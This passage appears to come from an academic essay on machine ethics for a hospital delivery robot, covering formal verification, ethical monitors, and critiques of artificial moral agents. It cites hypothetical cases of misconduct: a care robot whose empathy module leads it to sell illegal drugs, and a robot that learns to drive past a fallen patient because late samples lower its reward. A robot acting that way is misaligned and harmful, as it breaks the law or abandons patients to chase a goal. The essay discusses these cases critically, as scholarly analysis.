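| 15 minutes | 23 minutes | Too late, but the ward has known since minute 12 |
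| Nobody comes | Never | Lost, with the robot still in the corridor at dawn |

With the opposite priority, the robot would leave at minute 12 and could be back 16 minutes later. Some doctors might prefer that if the sample came from a patient bleeding in the operating theatre. To allow for this, the rules would need another exception, and the robot would need data on what each sample was for.

A ranked list of principles, like the one that guides an agent in Charisi, Dennis and colleagues' *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), has the same problem. Suppose "do no harm" ranks above "do not damage property". If a lost sample counts as damaged property, the robot stays. If it counts as harm to the patient in the theatre, both actions break the top principle and the robot cannot choose between them using the ranking alone.

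Once the hospital has settled the priority, the developers can state a property for a model checker to prove, where B means "the robot believes that":

□(B(fallen) ∧ ¬B(released) → ¬leave)

In words, if the robot believes that someone is on the floor and does not believe that staff have released it, it does not leave. Dennis and colleagues also want proof that a robot drops its goals or breaks rules only for justified ethical reasons, such as saving a life. For the delivery robot, that property might be:

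□(abandon-delivery → B(fallen))

The developers should also use the checker to test whether every wait ends. It would return a run in which nobody answers and the robot waits until morning. They could make the robot ring a second number after two minutes and the emergency team after four. Even then, they would have to assume that somebody eventually answers in order to prove that the wait ends. Whether that assumption holds depends on how many people the hospital employs at night.

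### What the assessors and the programmers missed

None of these rules would help if the robot mistook the patient for a bag of laundry. Charisi and colleagues point out that a real robot must turn continuous sensor readings into yes-or-no statements before it can reason with them. Their ranked agent also relies on other parts of the system to identify which principles each action would break. If those parts do not recognize that driving on would leave someone in danger, the agent may drive on despite the proof.

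The assessors listed sensor failure, but their "low" rating is only an estimate until engineers test the scanner on people lying in different positions, some of them under blankets. In the seminar report *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, by Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues, Michael Fisher calls for strong verification that goes beyond estimates of probability, especially when robots deal with critical matters. The developers can apply this kind of verification to the robot's decision to stay, but they can only estimate how reliably the robot detects a body on a dark floor.

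Michael Milford argues in the same report that a robot that can recognise when it is uncertain is often far better than a slightly more accurate one that cannot. If the delivery robot could not tell a patient from a laundry bag, it could stop and alert the supervisor, who might ask through the speaker whether anyone was there.

Another problem is that rule 2 keeps the robot next to the patient, where it could block the emergency team it has just called. A conflict checker would not detect this, because no rule covers corridors. The assessors would not have foreseen it either, because they did not know that the robot would stay. Finding the problem requires comparing the hazard table with the rules. If somebody then turns the corridor hazard into a rule, such as "leave a gap wide enough for a bed", the checker can test it against rule 2.

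| | Ethical risk assessment | Formal machine ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | Developers and managers, ideally with porters, nurses and patients | Programmers write the rules; the robot's software applies them |
| When | Before purchase and design, and again after changes | Checks before use; decisions while the robot runs |
| What it produces | Hazards, ratings, mitigations and ways to check them | Rules, proofs and a log of decisions |
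| Displacement | Assessors can list the lost jobs but have no method for weighing them | Outside its scope |
| Technical risk | Covers sensors, batteries and hackers, mostly by judgement | Proves the choice of action, not the accuracy of the sensors |
| Evidence | Case studies of toys and hospital robots | Proofs, simulations and small laboratory trials |
| How it fails | Assessors overlook a hazard, or managers ignore the result | Someone writes a bad rule, or the robot acts on a false belief |

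The case studies mostly report the hazards people found, and the proofs and trials concern the decisions robots make. A hospital cannot use either kind of evidence to work out how many patients a method would protect.

### A monitor beside the main controller

The 2016 edition of BS 8611 suggests an "ethical verification system", a monitor that runs independently of the main controller. Such a system could combine the two approaches.

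On the delivery robot, several of these monitors could be based on the hazard table, with one each for patients' health, clear corridors and the safety of the samples. At minute 12, if nobody had come, the health monitor would favour staying, the sample monitor would favour leaving, and the corridor monitor might favour moving the robot against the wall. The priority in the formal rules would decide between staying and leaving.

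It is unclear whether the current edition keeps the suggestion. BSI (2023) revised the clause that contained it, but its summary of the changes does not mention an ethical verification system. Developers who want to cite the standard in support of such a monitor would need to check the full text of the 2023 edition.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends a similar pairing, in which developers design ethical hazards out of the robot before use and add run-time techniques such as an ethical black box. The article also calls it unethical "by definition" to leave ethical harms for people to discover or handle once the robot is in use.

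That view is right that problems should be discovered in advance, but too strict in requiring that they all be handled in advance. No designer can stop patients from falling, so the robot has to deal with each fall when it happens. The hospital would be at fault if it had never considered that a patient might fall, or if it had considered this and given the robot no rule for it.

### Should the robot have a moral role?

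So far, everyone has assumed that the robot should apply ethical rules. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject the usual arguments for robots that reason morally without a person's input at the time. They restrict the term *artificial moral agent* to robots whose reasoning is meant to go beyond safety and security. The table applies their replies to the delivery robot:

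| Argument for moral machines | Van Wynsberghe and Robbins' reply | On the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| They are inevitable | A machine can work in a morally charged place without a moral role, as a heart monitor does | The hospital could have kept its porters |
| They prevent harm | Safety features and limits on use already do this | A low scanner and an automatic call would protect the patient |
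| Complex robots are unpredictable | Restrict where people use them | Restriction is difficult, because samples come from the wards |
| The public will trust them | Open the algorithm to scrutiny, or give people codes of conduct and standards to rely on | Patients need to know who will answer the robot's call |
| They prevent misuse | It is often unclear what counts as misuse, and a refusal can limit people's freedom | A nurse may have good reason to send the robot away |
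| They reason better than people | Nobody has an agreed standard of moral truth, and people may lose moral skills | A robot does not get tired at night, but people still have to choose its priority |
| They teach us about morality | People do not reason by applying ethical theories | This is no reason for a hospital to buy one |

Their reply about misuse includes the example of a woman who tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car will not start because its breathalyser detects the drinks she had earlier. Most people would call the breathalyser sensible until they heard her story. Rule 2 could go wrong in the same way without its exception, because the robot would not leave even if a nurse had a better use for it.

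Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer the claim of inevitability with Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. It gives its result to the phone operator, who makes the decision. The delivery robot could similarly call the supervisor and let her decide whether it should stay. This is good advice in a hospital, where somebody is awake all night. But the designers still have to choose what the robot does until she replies. It can wait one minute without harm, but if it waits 13, the sample will be lost.

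*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) is a joint reply to the critique, but its contributors answer separately and often disagree. Fabio Fossa argues that the Corti example proves little because people still carry out the task. He would count an automatic system as a moral agent if it replaced the phone operators altogether. By this reasoning, a robot that replaces porters takes over whatever moral role the porters had, even if the hospital thought it was only buying a way to move things.

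Fossa also considers programming machines to freeze whenever a situation calls for moral judgement, but notes that they would no longer be autonomous and would lose much of their appeal. For a delivery robot, freezing and calling for help is a good start, and it becomes a problem only if nobody comes.

Ben Byford, another contributor, points out that people are often too slow to make the decision themselves, as in driving. This argument is weak here because the supervisor has 12 minutes, though she may be too busy to use them. The UK-RAS Network applies the principle "ought implies can" to ships' captains who monitor several vessels from a remote centre, and concludes that the operation must let them keep all the vessels safe. It also expects such a centre to need several ships per captain to pay for itself. A hospital that replaces its porters to save money will have the same incentive to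 give one supervisor a dozen robots, and she may then have three calls to answer at once.

The disagreement may matter less for this robot than it first appears. Alejandro Rosas argues that today's healthcare robots can follow fixed rules of the form "if the facts are these, do this", like a cash machine, without any moral reasoning. The delivery robot's four rules fit that description because the hospital weighed the patient against the sample before the robot started work. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reasonably call it just a safe robot.

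They also want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield replies in the joint paper that a moratorium was premature, because nobody had begun to develop explicit ethical agents commercially. He agrees that such agents are not inevitable, and would want public consultation before anyone used them. For the delivery robot, the moratorium might change only how it is advertised. That matters because a patient who has heard that the robot is "ethical" may expect it to comfort her or help her up, and it can do neither.

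### Ethics in the operating system

While van Wynsberghe and Robbins would leave moral reasoning out of robots, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, want it built into the operating system, beneath everything else the robot does. In their opening story, set in 2084, a healthcare company finds that its robots' lack of empathy is shortening the lives of terminally ill patients, so it installs an empathy module from another firm. One robot is caring for a dying man whose young daughter will be left with nothing. It comes across a television drama in which a teacher with cancer makes and sells illegal drugs to provide for his family, and the module instructs the robot to do the same.

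To prevent this, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would put an *ethical substrate* between the robot's sensors and motors and all its higher-level software. The substrate would have to approve every action. Ideally, it would also check every new or altered module. Their worked example uses standard deontic logic, which they admit is problematic but consider good enough for illustration:

1. A care module obliges the robot to look after a poor patient's needs, and this patient needs money.
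2. The robot must have money before it can give any.
3. Its only way to get money is to sell drugs.
4. Selling drugs is illegal, and the robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts.

Each module passes when checked alone. When Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave a theorem prover all the modules' rules together with the robot's knowledge, the prover found the contradiction.

Suppose the laboratory complains about late samples, and the hospital buys a punctuality module for its delivery robot. The module's only rule is to deliver every sample before it expires, without exceptions. This rule can conflict with the duty to stay with a fallen patient, though the conflict isn't apparent from the rule alone.

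Even the combined check might not expose the problem in time, because it uses the information the robot has when the check runs. If a technician installs the module while nobody is lying on the floor, the two rules will not contradict each other until a patient falls. The hospital would do better with a tool that searches through possible events, as the checkers for SLEEC rules do.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest repairing a contradiction with as few changes as possible. On the delivery robot, deleting either the rule about samples or the rule about patients counts as one change. Counting changes doesn't determine which duty matters more, so people still have to decide that.

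Their argument is stronger when somebody has a motive to remove a rule. Their example is speed limiters in cars, many of which owners can disable without making the car harder to drive. A manager under pressure over late samples would have a similar reason to switch off rule 2. If the rule were in the operating system, she would probably need the manufacturer's help. A nurse must still be able to push the robot out of the way, so the protection should block changes to the rules but not orders to move.

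In 2015 this was still a proposal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots, and they noted that very few people had the training to verify such software. Their own laboratory's system did not meet their requirement, because the robot's main software called it only when a situation seemed ethically charged. A fast, shallow layer then decided whether to pass the problem to a layer that compared it with past cases, and then to slower layers of formal logic. If the delivery robot mistook the patient for laundry, nothing would trigger a system like this to reason about her.

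Adam Poulsen, in the joint reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, would put safe design first and allow ethical decisions only within its limits. He describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer, to preserve their independence, but takes back control if the user is about to hit something. Under this approach, the delivery robot's protective stop would override its ethical rules, so the robot could not squeeze past the fallen woman's legs even if another patient's life depended on the sample.

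Susan and Michael Anderson point out in the same paper that the right action may involve some harm, as when a childcare robot pushes a child over to stop him running in front of a car. Poulsen's order would apparently rule out that push. His order is still the better choice for a robot that is a heavy cabinet on wheels with no arms, because almost any push it gave a patient would do more harm than good.

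### Who answers for the patient?

Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, argue that people can trust an autonomous robot only if they know which ethical principles it applies and can predict how it will apply them. People also need repeated good experiences with the robot and explanations of its actions that they can understand afterwards. The delivery robot's rules do well by this standard because the hospital could print all four on a card for the ward. A robot that had learnt from experience when to stop for patients might make better decisions, but nobody could write down what it had learnt as a short list of rules.

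Alaieri and Vellino are less convincing about blame. They hold designers responsible when the designers write the rules, along with any owner who knew the rules. If the robot learns its own rules, they think the machine bears more of the responsibility. Suppose the delivery robot had learnt that late samples reduced its reward and had therefore driven past the patient. Blaming the robot would not compensate her, and the hospital could lessen its share of the blame by buying a less predictable machine. Alaieri and Vellino report a similar objection, that excusing owners and makers could encourage people to build dangerous robots.

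The Andersons want the blame to fall on the people who design and build the machine, and Rosas agrees when the robot gets its facts wrong. This is fair if the scanner was badly designed, but it lets the hospital off too lightly. Several people could be at fault for the same patient lying on the same floor:

| What went wrong | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|
| The scanner missed her in conditions it was supposed to handle | The manufacturer |
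| The rules put the sample first | Whoever approved that priority |
| The supervisor was dealing with two other robots | The managers who decided how many robots she had to watch |
| A technician had switched off rule 2 | The technician, and anyone who ordered it |
| The supervisor heard the call and ignored it | The supervisor |

A court might divide the blame differently, but all five people had a choice and the robot did not. Investigators would need the robot's log and a record of changes to its software to tell these cases apart.

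The investigators would not learn from the log why there was no porter in the corridor. They would need the hazard table, with the date of the assessment and the name of the manager who read the table's first row and went ahead.
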